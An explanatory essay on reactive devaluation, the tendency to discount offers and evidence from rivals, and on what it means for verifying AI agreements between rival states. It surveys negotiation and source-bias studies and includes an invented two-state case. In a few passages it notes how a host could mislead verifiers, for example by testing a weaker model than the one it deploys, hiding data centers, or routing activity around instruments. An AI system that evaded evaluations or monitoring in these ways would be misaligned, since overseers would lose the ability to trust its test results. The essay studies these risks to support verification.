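# Reactive devaluation and the verification of AI agreements between rivals

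## What is reactive devaluation, and where would AI verification meet it?

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to rate a proposal or concession lower because an adversary, or the other side in a negotiation, offered it. The Stanford psychologist Lee Ross and his colleague Constance Stillinger proposed the idea in 1988, and Ross later wrote a chapter on it, *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995). It is part of a body of research on why people continue conflicts that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would. In *Why Negotiations Fail* (1993), the legal scholar Robert Mnookin listed it as one of four barriers to agreement, along with strategic behavior, conflicts of interest between negotiators and the people they represent, and errors of judgment.

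Reactive devaluation means thinking less of an offer because of who made it. Suppose a tenant's heating fails for a month in winter, and she tells a friend that $300 off the rent would settle the matter. The next morning her landlord offers her $300 off, and she finds it insulting, though she would have gladly accepted it if a mediator had proposed it. Some of her second thoughts may be sensible, since a landlord who opens at $300 might well go to $400. The rest is reactive devaluation. She now sees $300 as poorer compensation for the same cold month because the landlord offered it.

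Bland and Ross (2008), in *Relational Barriers*, describe the effect a little more broadly, as devaluing compromises and concessions once they have been offered, especially by an adversary. An offer can therefore lose some of its appeal just by becoming available, whoever makes it. Between rivals, it matters most that the offer comes from an adversary. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, found, for instance, that Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when they believed Palestinians had written it.

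### AI verification

In AI verification, one party (the verifier) inspects the systems, sites or records of another (the host) to check that it is keeping to agreed rules on developing or using AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call the host the "Prover", a term from computer security. In their paper, the host can be a private company or a government that answers for the companies on its territory, and the verifier can be a government body or a third party. In a treaty between two rival states, each would normally be both host and verifier, showing its own compliance while checking the other's.

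Rivals want these checks before they accept limits because restraint by one side alone would put that side at a disadvantage. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had kept their word. If nobody can detect cheating, they argue, an agreement will probably change little. Baker and colleagues add that some dangers of AI cross borders, such as a system that makes it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. A state that takes care while its rival does not weakens its own industry and still faces the danger from the rival's systems.

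Politicians reason the same way. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that when an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the country would consider pausing the development of the most advanced AI if the risks became intolerable, he did not know, because he wondered whether China would pause too. The problem has since become more pressing. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research (the use of AI systems to improve AI) through international coordination. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI safety, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

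The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what a verifier would look at, from computing hardware to the results of safety tests. Four of these items come up often in the literature.

Computing power means the specialized chips that AI runs on, including how many a country or company has, where they are and what they are being used for. Chips are physical, so inspectors can count them, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

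A training run is the computation in which a model learns from data. At the scale that worries governments, it occupies thousands of chips for months. A verifier may want to know how much computation a run used, or whether it used the code and data the host declared.

Evaluation results are scores from tests of a finished or half-finished model. Testers give the model tasks, such as breaking into a computer network or answering questions essential to building a biological weapon. Developers and governments use the scores to judge whether the model is safe to release and what protections it needs.

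Safeguards are those protections, for example filters that block certain requests or a second system that screens the model's answers.

A rule on any of these has to become a specific claim before anyone can check it. Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification equipment and so has an interest in the matter, gives examples in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. A host might claim that certain chips are only running existing models, not training new ones, or that the model it uses inside its own laboratories is the one that passed an agreed set of tests. Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier has to check such declarations and also establish that the host has left nothing out, including whole data centers.

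A state can do some of this without the host's help. Analysts with satellite photographs can find a large data center and estimate its power supply. They cannot see what the machines inside are computing, and Harack and colleagues conclude that a state's own means of watching others are of limited use here. For most of what matters in AI, the verifier will depend on material that the host produces or on instruments that the host allows into its buildings. The verifier must then judge something that comes from a rival, which Ross and his colleagues found people do badly. Verification largely replaces trust in the other side, but somebody still has to decide what the material is worth. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that even when the parties to a treaty have unambiguously defined a condition for ending it, they may struggle to produce evidence that all of them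 trust.

### Proposals, evidence and data

A rival can offer a proposal, a claim backed by evidence, or a continuing stream of verification data. Each calls for a different judgment, and the sender's identity matters differently to each. People who write about trust between AI powers often don't distinguish them.

The recipient of a proposal has to judge whether it serves the recipient's own interests, and can mostly do so by reading the terms. Who wrote the proposal may be a hint, as it was with the landlord's letter, but a draft treaty binds both parties in the same way whoever wrote it.

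The recipient of a claim has to decide whether it is true, and it is reasonable to give a good deal of weight to who sent it. Evaluation results are an awkward case. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, name the main difficulties with evaluations as making sure the testers examined the right model, keeping the process secure for both parties, and having a test that works. A host that wanted to mislead could test a weaker model than the one it means to use, and a verifier reading the report would see only the score.

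Verification data come from instruments such as power meters or devices that record network traffic. Their value depends on whether the host could have tampered with the readings or routed some activity around the instruments. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a scheme in which the verifier keeps a time-stamped digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data center, and can later require the host to show that its declared work matches. Such a scheme relies much less on the host's honesty than an evaluation report does, provided the verifier trusts the equipment.

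An invented case shows how each could lose value because of who sent it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and would not carry out such a run without monitoring. In the invented case, two rival states, Aldia and Borea, are negotiating a similar agreement.

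Aldia proposes a figure for the threshold. A month earlier, advisers in Borea had circulated the same figure in an internal memo and judged it slightly favorable to Borea. Now that Aldia has proposed it, they conclude that Aldia must have found a way to train dangerous models below the threshold, and they recommend refusal. If they had evidence of such a method, their change of mind would be ordinary learning, but they have none.

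Suppose the two sides sign anyway. Aldia sends over an evaluation report showing that its newest model gave dangerous help on 3 of 200 questions about pathogens, which is under the agreed limit. Borean ministers dismiss the report as being for show. Some caution is reasonable, because a host could easily test the wrong model. But last spring the ministers took less than a day to accept a similar report from a company in a neutral country, which had just as much to gain from a clean result and no better record of honesty. They treated the two reports differently only because of the country each came from.

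Meanwhile, sealed power meters that engineers from both countries installed together send Borea readings from Aldia's largest data center. One night, forty minutes of readings go missing. Borea's meters at home lose about as much in an average month, and its engineers blame the connectors. But Borea's analysts record the gap in Aldia's readings as a suspected secret training run. Such a run needs thousands of chips for months, and forty minutes could hide almost none of it.

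The damage differs in each episode. If Borea marks down the proposal, it loses an agreement it wanted. If it marks down the evaluation, it remains as frightened of Aldia's model as before, and may be readier to cut corners on its own model. If it marks down the data, it could accuse a partner that has complied and bring down the agreement.

Only the first episode is reactive devaluation as Ross and his colleagues used the term, since they wrote about compromises and concessions. The idea could plausibly extend to evidence and instrument readings, but that extension needs its own support.

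### Neighboring reasons for saying no

Rivals turn down each other's offers and reports for several reasons, and most refusals probably mix them.

General distrust is an attitude toward the rival as a whole, and it exists before any particular offer. A negotiator can believe the other government is treacherous and still read its draft fairly. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) builds its case for an AI safety pact on that possibility. It argues that each side needs enough confidence that the other is constrained, but doesn't need to trust it beyond that. Devaluation can also occur without distrust, as it did with the tenant, who never doubted that her landlord would pay the $300.

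A negotiator may also refuse an offer she privately likes because she hopes for a better one. Bland and Ross class such bluffing and foot-dragging as tactical barriers and reactive devaluation as a psychological one, because the person who devalues an offer sincerely believes it is poor. Outsiders find the two hard to tell apart, since governments do not publish what they privately think of a rival's terms. The two need different remedies, because better terms will usually end a bluff but may themselves be devalued if they come from the same rival. In AI, a government would be using a tactic if it publicly denounced a rival's safety report as propaganda while its own scientists studied it with interest.

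Reactive devaluation is hardest to separate from a well-founded judgment that the source lies. A verifier is right to give less belief to a host that has faked results before or that stands to gain a great deal from one false report. The warranted discount is how much less weight evidence deserves given how likely its source is to mislead. Any further reduction because of who the source is counts as excess discount. Demanding proof from everybody is not a sign of bias either. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants tamper-evident records of what AI systems do, and does not want developers to be the only ones who hold them. A verifier who asks the same of its own country's companies as of the rival's is applying one standard to both. If it asks only the rival, it may have a good reason, such as the rival's record, or it may be devaluing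 the evidence because it comes from a rival.

Competing AI companies face the same difficulty on a smaller scale when one publishes safety results and the others have to decide what to make of them. Two questions therefore apply to both states and companies. Will the recipient of a rival's safety evidence, evaluation results or verification data believe it less than the rival's record and incentives justify? And what arrangements have led rivals to accept each other's data anyway?

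## What have negotiation experiments found?

In most experiments on reactive devaluation, researchers show everybody the same terms but vary what they say about who proposed them or whether they are really on offer. If ratings then differ, the label caused the difference. This design is good at showing that attributing a proposal to a rival lowers its rating, but much worse at showing how much of the drop is excessive, because a rival's authorship can be a good reason for caution.

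### Disarmament on the sidewalk

In 1986 Stillinger, Ross and two colleagues stopped people on the sidewalk and described a plan for nuclear disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union would each halve their long-range weapons at once, then keep cutting until neither had any nuclear weapons left, early in the next century. Some people heard that President Ronald Reagan had proposed the plan, some that a group of unnamed policy analysts had, and some that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had. (The terms really were Gorbachev's, from an offer that many officials in Washington had met with suspicion earlier that year.)

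In the 1995 chapter, Ross reports that 90% of respondents called the plan favorable to the United States or even-handed when the researchers credited it to Reagan. The figure was 80% when they credited it to the analysts and 44% when they credited it to Gorbachev.

Attributing the proposal to Reagan raised support ten points above the analysts' figure, and attributing it to Gorbachev lowered support thirty-six points below it, so most of the gap came from marking down the rival rather than favoring the home side. But an American who knew nothing about missile counts could sensibly have reasoned that the Soviet leader would not propose something that hurt the Soviet Union. Some Western strategists worried, for example, that abolishing nuclear weapons would leave Western Europe facing a larger Soviet army. Nobody can tell from the survey how many of the thirty-six points came from such reasoning.

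The same group then studied a dispute at Stanford, where students were pressing the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. The researchers described two compromises. Under a "specific divestment" plan, the university would immediately sell its shares in companies that dealt with the South African police or military. Under a "deadline" plan, a committee would watch events for two years, and the university would sell all the disputed shares if the committee was not satisfied with progress.

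Students were less likely to rank a plan as the bigger concession when they read that the university was about to adopt it. Of those who read that the university was about to adopt the deadline plan, 85% ranked specific divestment as the bigger concession. The figure was 69% among students who heard nothing about the university's intentions and 40% among those who read that it was about to adopt specific divestment.

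In this experiment, the source stays the same and only the plan's availability changes, which rules out one innocent explanation. But a suspicious student could still have reasoned that administrators would pick whichever plan cost them least.

Stanford eventually announced a plan of its own, and students rated it lower than they had when it was one of several possibilities. The survey concerned a real decision with real stakes, but unlike the other studies, it had no random assignment, so the ratings may have fallen because students heard good arguments against the plan in the meantime.

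In a later study by Mark Lepper, Ross and two colleagues, students considered a summer job for which a professor might offer either money or authorship of a publication. Students tended to find whichever reward the professor offered less attractive than the other. In one respect this is the cleanest of the four cases, because a student has no reason to see the professor as an enemy and everybody knows what money is worth.

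None of the four studies appears to have been published in a journal. The paper on the disarmament and divestment surveys was under review at the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 1991 but seems never to have appeared. *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (Malhotra and Ginges, 2010) still lists the summer-job paper as an unpublished manuscript. Readers know the findings mainly through summaries by Ross, who was an author of all four studies. The most quoted figures, 90% and 44%, therefore rest on sampling and questionnaires that outside reviewers never approved for publication. They are good reasons to suspect an effect, but they don't reliably indicate its size.

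### Israeli and Palestinian plans

Maoz and colleagues published the first thorough test of reactive devaluation, using real peace proposals in three studies. In the first, Israeli Jews rated an Israeli plan lower when it was credited to Palestinians. It is hard to attribute this to a shrewd reading of the terms, because Israel's government had drafted them with Israel's interests in mind.

In the second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs read a Palestinian plan, and each group devalued it when the researchers attributed it to the other side. Neither group was unusually suspicious, and the theory predicts the same reaction from any pair of antagonists.

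The researchers also presented a proposal as the work of the Israeli government, which was dovish at the time, meaning it favored compromise with the Palestinians. Israeli Arabs saw the proposal as relatively bad for their own people and good for the Jews, and Jewish hawks, who opposed such compromise, saw it as relatively bad for Israel and good for the Arabs. Jewish doves did not. The hawks devalued a plan from their own elected government, which suggests that people devalue proposals from political opponents even within their own country. A government that signs an agreement with a foreign rival may therefore have trouble winning support for it at home, even from citizens who don't object to its terms.

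The third study looked at construal, or how people interpret what they read. A peace plan might promise "adequate security arrangements". A reader who thinks her own government wrote the phrase may picture soldiers staying along the border, while one who thinks the other side wrote it may picture them leaving within a year. Both ratings are then honest, but they differ because the readers have different plans in mind. If construal explains part of the effect, more precise drafting should shrink it. It probably would not remove it, since Malhotra and Ginges cite this paper as evidence that people devalue a rival's offer even when the terms are detailed and leave little room for interpretation.

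Partisans who live far from a conflict also seem to judge a peace plan by who they think wrote it. The blog post *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases* excerpts an essay by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon, which describes pro-Israeli Americans reading a hypothetical peace plan. These readers saw the plan as biased toward the Palestinians when they believed Palestinians had written it, and as even-handed when they believed Israelis had. Kahneman and Renshon list this effect among several errors of judgment that push leaders toward confrontation.

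### Does deliberation help?

Participants in these studies made their decisions alone, which governments seldom do. In a cabinet or delegation, someone might point out that the members liked the same text last week. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) tested whether discussion reduces reactive devaluation and two other biases. Some participants judged a proposal alone, while others discussed it in online chatrooms, either as equals or as advisers to a leader who made the final decision.

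Neither mixed groups nor groups of similar people showed significantly less bias after discussion than individuals did, and the two kinds of group did about equally well. Presumably all the members leaned the same way before the discussion, so there was nobody to correct the others.

This may be the most important study for establishing reactive devaluation, because Ross had no part in it and had helped to write nearly everything before it. Together with the work by Maoz and colleagues, it gives fairly strong evidence that the effect exists, but the size of the effect in real diplomacy remains unknown. The participants in all these studies were passers-by, students and members of the public, who knew little about the subject and had nothing at stake in their answers. A career negotiator knows more, and so should rely less on who wrote a proposal when judging it, but has also spent years dealing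 with the other side.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, reran the same three tasks with simulated participants. Each was an instance of the language model GPT-4o, given a real respondent's survey answers and asked to reply as that person would. The simulated individuals matched the direction of the human results in all three tasks, and the simulated groups did so in five of six comparisons. This adds less than it might appear to, because the model may simply have learned from its training text that people behave this way. The researchers recommend such simulations as a cheap way to choose which experiments to run on people.

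### A survey that found no penalty

Malhotra and Ginges report the main contrary result. They started from the fixed-pie belief, that whatever one side gains the other must lose. The US congressman Floyd Spence applied this belief to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons. He argued that the Russians would accept only a treaty that served their interests, and that such a treaty could not serve American ones. By this logic, Israelis should like a peace deal less when they learn that Palestinians like it.

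In the spring of 2006, interviewers telephoned 450 Israelis, about 94% of them Jewish, to ask about the Geneva Accords, a plan for two states that unofficial Israeli and Palestinian delegations had negotiated in 2003. They asked respondents to imagine recent polls showing that a majority of Israelis supported the accords or that a majority opposed them, or told them there was no information on Israeli opinion. They did the same for Palestinian opinion, assigning each respondent at random to one of the nine combinations. Respondents then said whether the accords would be good for Israel, whether both sides would carry them out, and whether they themselves would vote for them.

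Palestinian opinion by itself made almost no difference to the Israeli respondents. When told that most Palestinians supported the accords, 48% said they would vote for them, compared with 52% when told that most Palestinians opposed them, a difference that could easily be chance. The opinion of fellow Israelis mattered far more, with 57% saying they would vote for the accords when told that most Israelis were in favor and 39% when told that most were against.

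| Share who would vote for the accords | Most Palestinians support | No information on Palestinians | Most Palestinians oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Israelis support | 59% | 58% | 54% |
| No information on Israelis | 49% | 55% | 49% |
| Most Israelis oppose | 36% | 30% | 52% |

Malhotra and Ginges also predicted that people may prefer a deal that both publics like, or dislike, about equally, because they know that a lopsided deal tends to collapse when the side that got the worse of it delays carrying it out. The balanced combinations run down the diagonal of the table from top left to bottom right. On average, 55% of respondents in those groups would vote for the accords, against 46% of the others. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p slightly under 0.07). Respondents in the balanced groups also thought the two sides were more likely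 to carry out the accords, and that belief accounted for their extra votes.

The balance effect comes almost entirely from the bottom row, where most Israelis opposed the accords. There the balanced combination led the adjacent combinations by sixteen and twenty-two points. It led by six points at most where most Israelis supported the accords or where respondents knew nothing of Israeli opinion. Only about 48 people heard each combination, so any single figure in the table could be off by some fourteen points in either direction.

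That bottom row would look like reactive devaluation without the middle figure. Among Israelis who disliked the deal, 36% would vote for it if Palestinians liked it and 52% if Palestinians disliked it too. But with no news of Palestinian opinion, the share was 30%, and if these Israelis were fixed-pie thinkers, it should have fallen between the other two.

The finding is harder to interpret because the manipulation check, which tests whether participants took in what they were told, gave weak results. Malhotra and Ginges asked respondents how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that most Palestinians supported the accords. Respondents told that a majority supported them averaged 3.5, and those told that a majority did not averaged 3.0. Even the first group leaned toward disbelief, and people who do not believe that Palestinians like a deal can hardly devalue it for that reason.

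However, this cannot be the whole explanation. The imaginary polls of Israelis also shifted beliefs by half a point, from 2.7 to 3.2, but they moved the vote by eighteen points. So a half-point shift was enough to change votes when the news concerned the respondents' own side.

Malhotra and Ginges probably tested something slightly different from what Maoz and colleagues had tested. Their respondents heard that ordinary Palestinians approved of the accords, not that Palestinians had written them. Negotiators from both sides had written the accords. A rival who drafts a text has had the chance to hide something in it, but a rival public that likes the finished text has not. Both results can therefore be true, and an offer can lose support when a rival wrote it but lose little when a rival approves of it. For an agreement that depends on years of cooperation, such as one with inspections, a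 rival's satisfaction could even be reassuring.

The two papers also disagree about hawks. Malhotra and Ginges measured hawkishness by asking whether Israel should ever give up Judea and Samaria, the Israeli name for the West Bank. Hawks were less likely to vote for the accords, but news about either public's opinion affected hawks and doves in much the same way.

### Why an offer loses value

Ross offers several explanations, which probably work together. The simplest is that people who cannot judge a proposal directly treat the other side's willingness to make it as a clue to its value. This is good reasoning up to a point, as Ross grants. But people discount too much when they already know what the terms are worth to them and change their minds anyway, or when they assume that anything good for the rival must be bad for them.

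Reactive devaluation can also arise more slowly, through closer scrutiny. Any thirty-page draft contains a few vague clauses, and a lawyer who reads the other side's draft for traps might find six. If her own colleague had written the same draft, she would have skimmed it and found one. All six objections may be sound, but her comparison of the two sides' drafts is unfair because she searched one harder than the other. The bias is hard for her to notice because she can defend every point she raises.

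Ross's next explanation, which does not require an adversary, is that people often want a thing more when someone withholds it and less when they can have it. Psychologists call the first effect reactance, a push against limits on one's freedom to choose. This explanation would account for the Stanford students who preferred whichever plan the university was not offering, and for the students in the summer-job study.

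Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 missiles and offer to scrap 500. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, each side counts its own sacrifice as 1,000 and the rival's as 500, so both reject an even trade. Ross includes loss aversion because a compromise always requires the recipient to give something up. It makes agreement harder whoever writes the terms, but it cannot explain the sidewalk survey, in which Americans would have given up the same missiles under Reagan's plan as under Gorbachev's.

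Finally, an offer can raise the recipient's aspirations. A union that has asked for a 5% raise for three years and is suddenly offered it may conclude that the company is doing better than it let on, and ask for 7%. The offer gives the union real information about the company, but it also makes a settlement the union would have welcomed a month earlier seem poor.

Clearer terms would help if people devalue a rival's offer because they draw suspicious inferences from it or scrutinize it one-sidedly, but not if they want whatever they cannot have. A safety report gives its reader nothing to hold out for or give up, so if reactive devaluation also applies to evidence, it would mostly have to work through inference and scrutiny.

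### What can a negotiator do about it?

Ross suggests asking the other side what it wants before offering anything. A party that has already said it values A above B will find it awkward to claim the opposite once A is offered. Because the offer answers a request, the recipient also has less reason to look for a hidden purpose. But a shrewd opponent may misstate its preferences, since saying that A matters a great deal invites the other side to demand more in return.

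Curhan, Neale and Ross (2004) tested something close to this remedy in *Dynamic Valuation*. Pairs of participants played a student and a financial aid officer and exchanged proposals face to face for the terms of a loan. In some versions they rated possible proposals before negotiating, and in some they talked briefly before the first offers. Both steps changed how much participants revised their opinions of the proposals and how often the pairs reached agreement.

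The experiment also showed that devaluation is less consistent than the earlier work implied. In the same loan negotiation, participants in the officer's role thought less of proposals after receiving them from the other side, but those in the student's role did not. The effect therefore depends partly on a person's position in the negotiation, so some recipients may not show it.

Participants in both roles came to like the proposals they had made or finally accepted. The researchers had predicted this from cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people bring their opinions into line with what they have done. The finding suggests that rivals who draft a text together may each come to see it as partly their own, and that some of the devaluation may wear off once both have signed. Ross's list does not spell out either point. Malhotra and Ginges's respondents were also judging a jointly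 negotiated text, which might be another reason they showed no penalty.

Ross's second remedy is for a party to offer a menu of concessions it is ready to make and let the other side choose one as a sign of good faith. Because the recipient picks the concession, it has less cause to feel cornered. But the menu also shows what is being withheld, and a recipient who wants one of the missing concessions may fixate on it.

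Explaining the motives behind an offer is meant to reduce suspicion. A recipient who does not know why a rival has suddenly become generous will usually assume a bad motive. If the rival says that the weapons cost too much, or that voters are impatient, the recipient can make sense of the offer without suspecting a trick. This works best when the recipient can confirm the reason independently, for instance from a published budget. Otherwise the recipient may trust the explanation no more than the offer.

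A mediator can take the rival's name off a proposal. Each side tells the mediator in confidence what it could accept, and the mediator proposes terms that neither side has to call its own or its rival's. The sidewalk survey offers some indirect support for this, since the unnamed analysts' plan did nearly as well as the president's, but it involved no mediator or negotiation. None of these experiments tested a menu or an explanation of motives. Of Ross's four suggestions, only finding out preferences first has been tested close to directly, among people bargaining over an imaginary loan.

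## Does the effect extend from offers to evidence?

Nearly all the negotiation experiments tested whether people wanted an offer, but someone reading a safety report has to decide whether to believe the report. Only some of the reasons people devalue a rival's offer would also apply to a rival's test results.

Reactance, loss aversion and raised aspirations should matter little, since a report gives its reader nothing to hold out for or give up. But loss aversion can return if a concession depends on the report. Suppose the invented state of Borea has promised to lift its export controls once the models of its rival, Aldia, pass the tests. A Borean minister who wants to keep the controls then has a motive to find the tests unconvincing.

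Suspicious inference should carry over to evidence in a slightly different form. Someone reading a rival's report reasons that the rival would send a clean result whether or not the model was safe. This suspicion is often more justified than suspicion of an offer, because a treaty can benefit both sides, while a rival with an unsafe model usually gains by hiding it.

One-sided scrutiny should carry over to evidence too, probably with more force, because an evaluation report involves many choices that a reader can question, such as how many attempts the model got at each task, which tools it had and who graded the answers. Vague wording matters as much as it does in a peace plan. A reader told that a model gives "no meaningful help" to a novice may picture a month of testing by specialists if she thinks her own country's laboratory wrote the report, but only an afternoon of testing if she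 thinks the rival wrote it.

### Unwelcome findings

Ross had studied one-sided scrutiny of evidence before he worked on negotiation. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. The researchers swapped the two studies' methods between groups of students, so neither finding always came with the better method.

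The students then rated the quality of each study from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found a deterrent effect 3.1 points above the other, and opponents rated it 1.8 points below. A 2014 repeat of the experiment with online participants produced the same pattern.

Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), saw similar behavior with arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Their participants argued against whatever contradicted their views and accepted supporting arguments without examining them. But people do not usually treat unwelcome evidence as a reason to believe the opposite. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), found that reading mixed evidence seldom moves moderates to an extreme position.

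These experiments varied what the evidence showed, not who sent it. They are still relevant to a rival's report, because most readers already have a view of the rival. Officials who think Aldia is reckless will check a clean evaluation line by line, but they may accept a report of a failed test without close scrutiny. They would then catch mistakes that favor Aldia and miss those that make it look worse.

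### The same research from a different country

To isolate the effect of the sender, researchers have to keep the evidence fixed and change its stated source. Harris, Marti and colleagues did this with 347 clinicians in England in *Explicit Bias Toward High-Income-Country Research* (2017). The clinicians believed they were taking a speed-reading survey, according to CU Anschutz's *Physicians may be biased against research from poor nations*. They read four research abstracts, each credited to an unnamed researcher at one of four universities. Each clinician went through both conditions (a crossover design), so the researchers could compare each person's responses across the two.

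When Harris and his colleagues changed an abstract's stated source from a poor country to a rich one, clinicians rated it as more relevant and were more willing to recommend it to a colleague. The researchers did not report a significant overall effect on ratings of the strength of the evidence, which is the judgment closest to the one a verifier has to make. A doctor in London might also reasonably wonder whether a result from a hospital with far less equipment applies to her own patients. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a country's name changes how people use research, but weaker evidence that it changes whether they believe it. It also did not test how people judge evidence from a rival, because poor countries are not England's rivals.

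*Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2023) examined a pair of actual rivals by counting how often American researchers cited papers by 751 of the most productive chemists outside the United States, 156 of them in China. Papers from China received about half as many American citations as papers from elsewhere. Some of that gap could reflect quality, so the study matched each Chinese paper with a similar one from another country. American researchers were still 28% less likely to cite the Chinese paper. No other leading country in chemistry had such a discount, and China's had not shrunk in two decades.

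Ethnic prejudice is an unlikely explanation, because American researchers showed no similar discount toward scientists with Chinese names who worked outside China. The discount was about half as large for scientists in China who had trained partly in the United States. This suggests that familiarity matters considerably, since American researchers are more likely to have met those scientists. A researcher who has never read a paper doesn't disbelieve it, so the 28% figure reflects neglect at least as much as distrust.

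The neglect is probably mutual. *Paper Tiger?*, a later paper by Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay on many scientific fields, found that Chinese researchers favor work from their own country more than researchers in any other major country do. If the same habits hold in AI, each side may neglect the other's safety research before anyone has decided whether to trust it.

### Opponents who still persuade

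A source from the opposing side can still persuade people. In 2012, Guisinger and Saunders asked about 2,000 Americans nine foreign-policy questions for *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*. Some respondents read only a short background note. Others also read an opinion that many experts held, for instance that the United States should not retaliate against China for manipulating its currency. The researchers kept the wording of each opinion the same but attributed it to Democratic experts, Republican experts or experts of no stated party.

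The table shows the percentage-point change in agreement with the experts on three of the issues, compared with people who read only the background. The experts wanted the country to make more use of the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement process and to adopt cap and trade, a system of tradable permits for greenhouse gas emissions.

| Issue and respondents | Own party's experts | Experts of no stated party | Opposing party's experts |
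|---|---|---|---|
| China's currency, Democrats | +16 | +23 | +12 |
| China's currency, Republicans | +20 | +16 | +18 |
| Trade disputes, Democrats | +20 | +16 | +4 |
| Trade disputes, Republicans | +34 | +23 | +23 |
| Cap and trade, Democrats | 0 | +1 | −11 |
| Cap and trade, Republicans | +11 | 0 | 0 |

On China's currency, the opposing party's experts were nearly as persuasive as the respondents' own. But on cap and trade, which nearly 60% of Democrats already supported, hearing that Republican experts agreed with them cut Democrats' support by 11 points. This is close to reactive devaluation in its original sense, because some Democrats turned against their own position when the other side adopted it.

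Guisinger and Saunders attribute the difference to how far the parties had already split. Before hearing from any expert, Democrats and Republicans held similar views on China's currency but were about forty points apart on cap and trade. Where the public has not yet taken sides, people seem to judge an opponent's information mostly by its content. Trade disputes fit this explanation less well. Neither party had firm views on them, and 74% of Democrats answered "don't know", yet Republican experts hardly changed Democrats' views.

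American political parties are not military rivals, and these respondents heard opinions rather than test results. Still, the pattern gives some reason to set up exchanges of technical data early, while questions such as how to count chips are too obscure for most people to have taken a side.

### What nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to have taken one AI safety report and varied the country or company named as its author. The closest is *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), in which 403 American adults debated a chatbot about either government surveillance or social media. Some read that a Chinese company had built the chatbot and others that an American company had, but they all talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against whatever the person believed.

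Participants moved about ten points toward the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale with either the Chinese or the American label. The researchers had predicted that the Chinese label would make the chatbot less persuasive. Their test could rule out only differences larger than about 0.28 standard deviations, so the Chinese label could still make the chatbot slightly less persuasive.

Before the conversation, however, people who expected a Chinese chatbot trusted its honesty and good intentions less, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, though they thought it just as competent. This lower trust may matter more for a safety report than it did for a debate. People can judge an argument about social media for themselves, but without access to the model they cannot check a test score and have to rely on the honesty of whoever ran the test.

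Other evidence is indirect. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 Chinese users of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and ChatGPT. Those who trusted their country's institutions more also felt more trust in DeepSeek, though a survey cannot show that one caused the other. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling in which Americans preferred testing by independent experts to companies testing their own systems or direct government testing. The poll did not test whether people would believe the same result less if it came from a company.

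Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by giving AI specialists in several countries the same evaluation report, credited to a domestic laboratory, a neutral institute or a rival's laboratory, and asking how likely the model is to be safe. They would also need to ask how often each source would falsify a report, to tell whether the specialists discounted a report more than that risk warranted.

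### When a language model does the reading

An agreement covering large data centers could produce far more logs and test records than analysts could read, so governments would probably have language models sort and summarize them. A bias in those models about the source of evidence could then affect thousands of judgments in the same way.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and one from the French company Mistral. The models first wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. Some conditions named no author, while others credited the statement to another AI system or to a person of a given nationality.

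When no author was named, the four models agreed with the statements at average rates above 90%, whichever model had written them. Crediting a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four. Agreement fell most in DeepSeek's model, by about 6 points overall and 24 points on politics and international relations. On those topics, it fell 14 points in Grok 2 and fewer than 3 in o3-mini.

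In one case, DeepSeek's model rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should support Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. The model was apparently penalizing a mismatch between the author and the opinion, not a weakness in the argument. On the war in Gaza, however, it agreed slightly more with statements credited to Chinese people and slightly less with those credited to Americans.

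A state therefore cannot assume that a model built at home will favor its side. These were ratings of political opinions, though, and a model may behave differently when rating a table of test scores.

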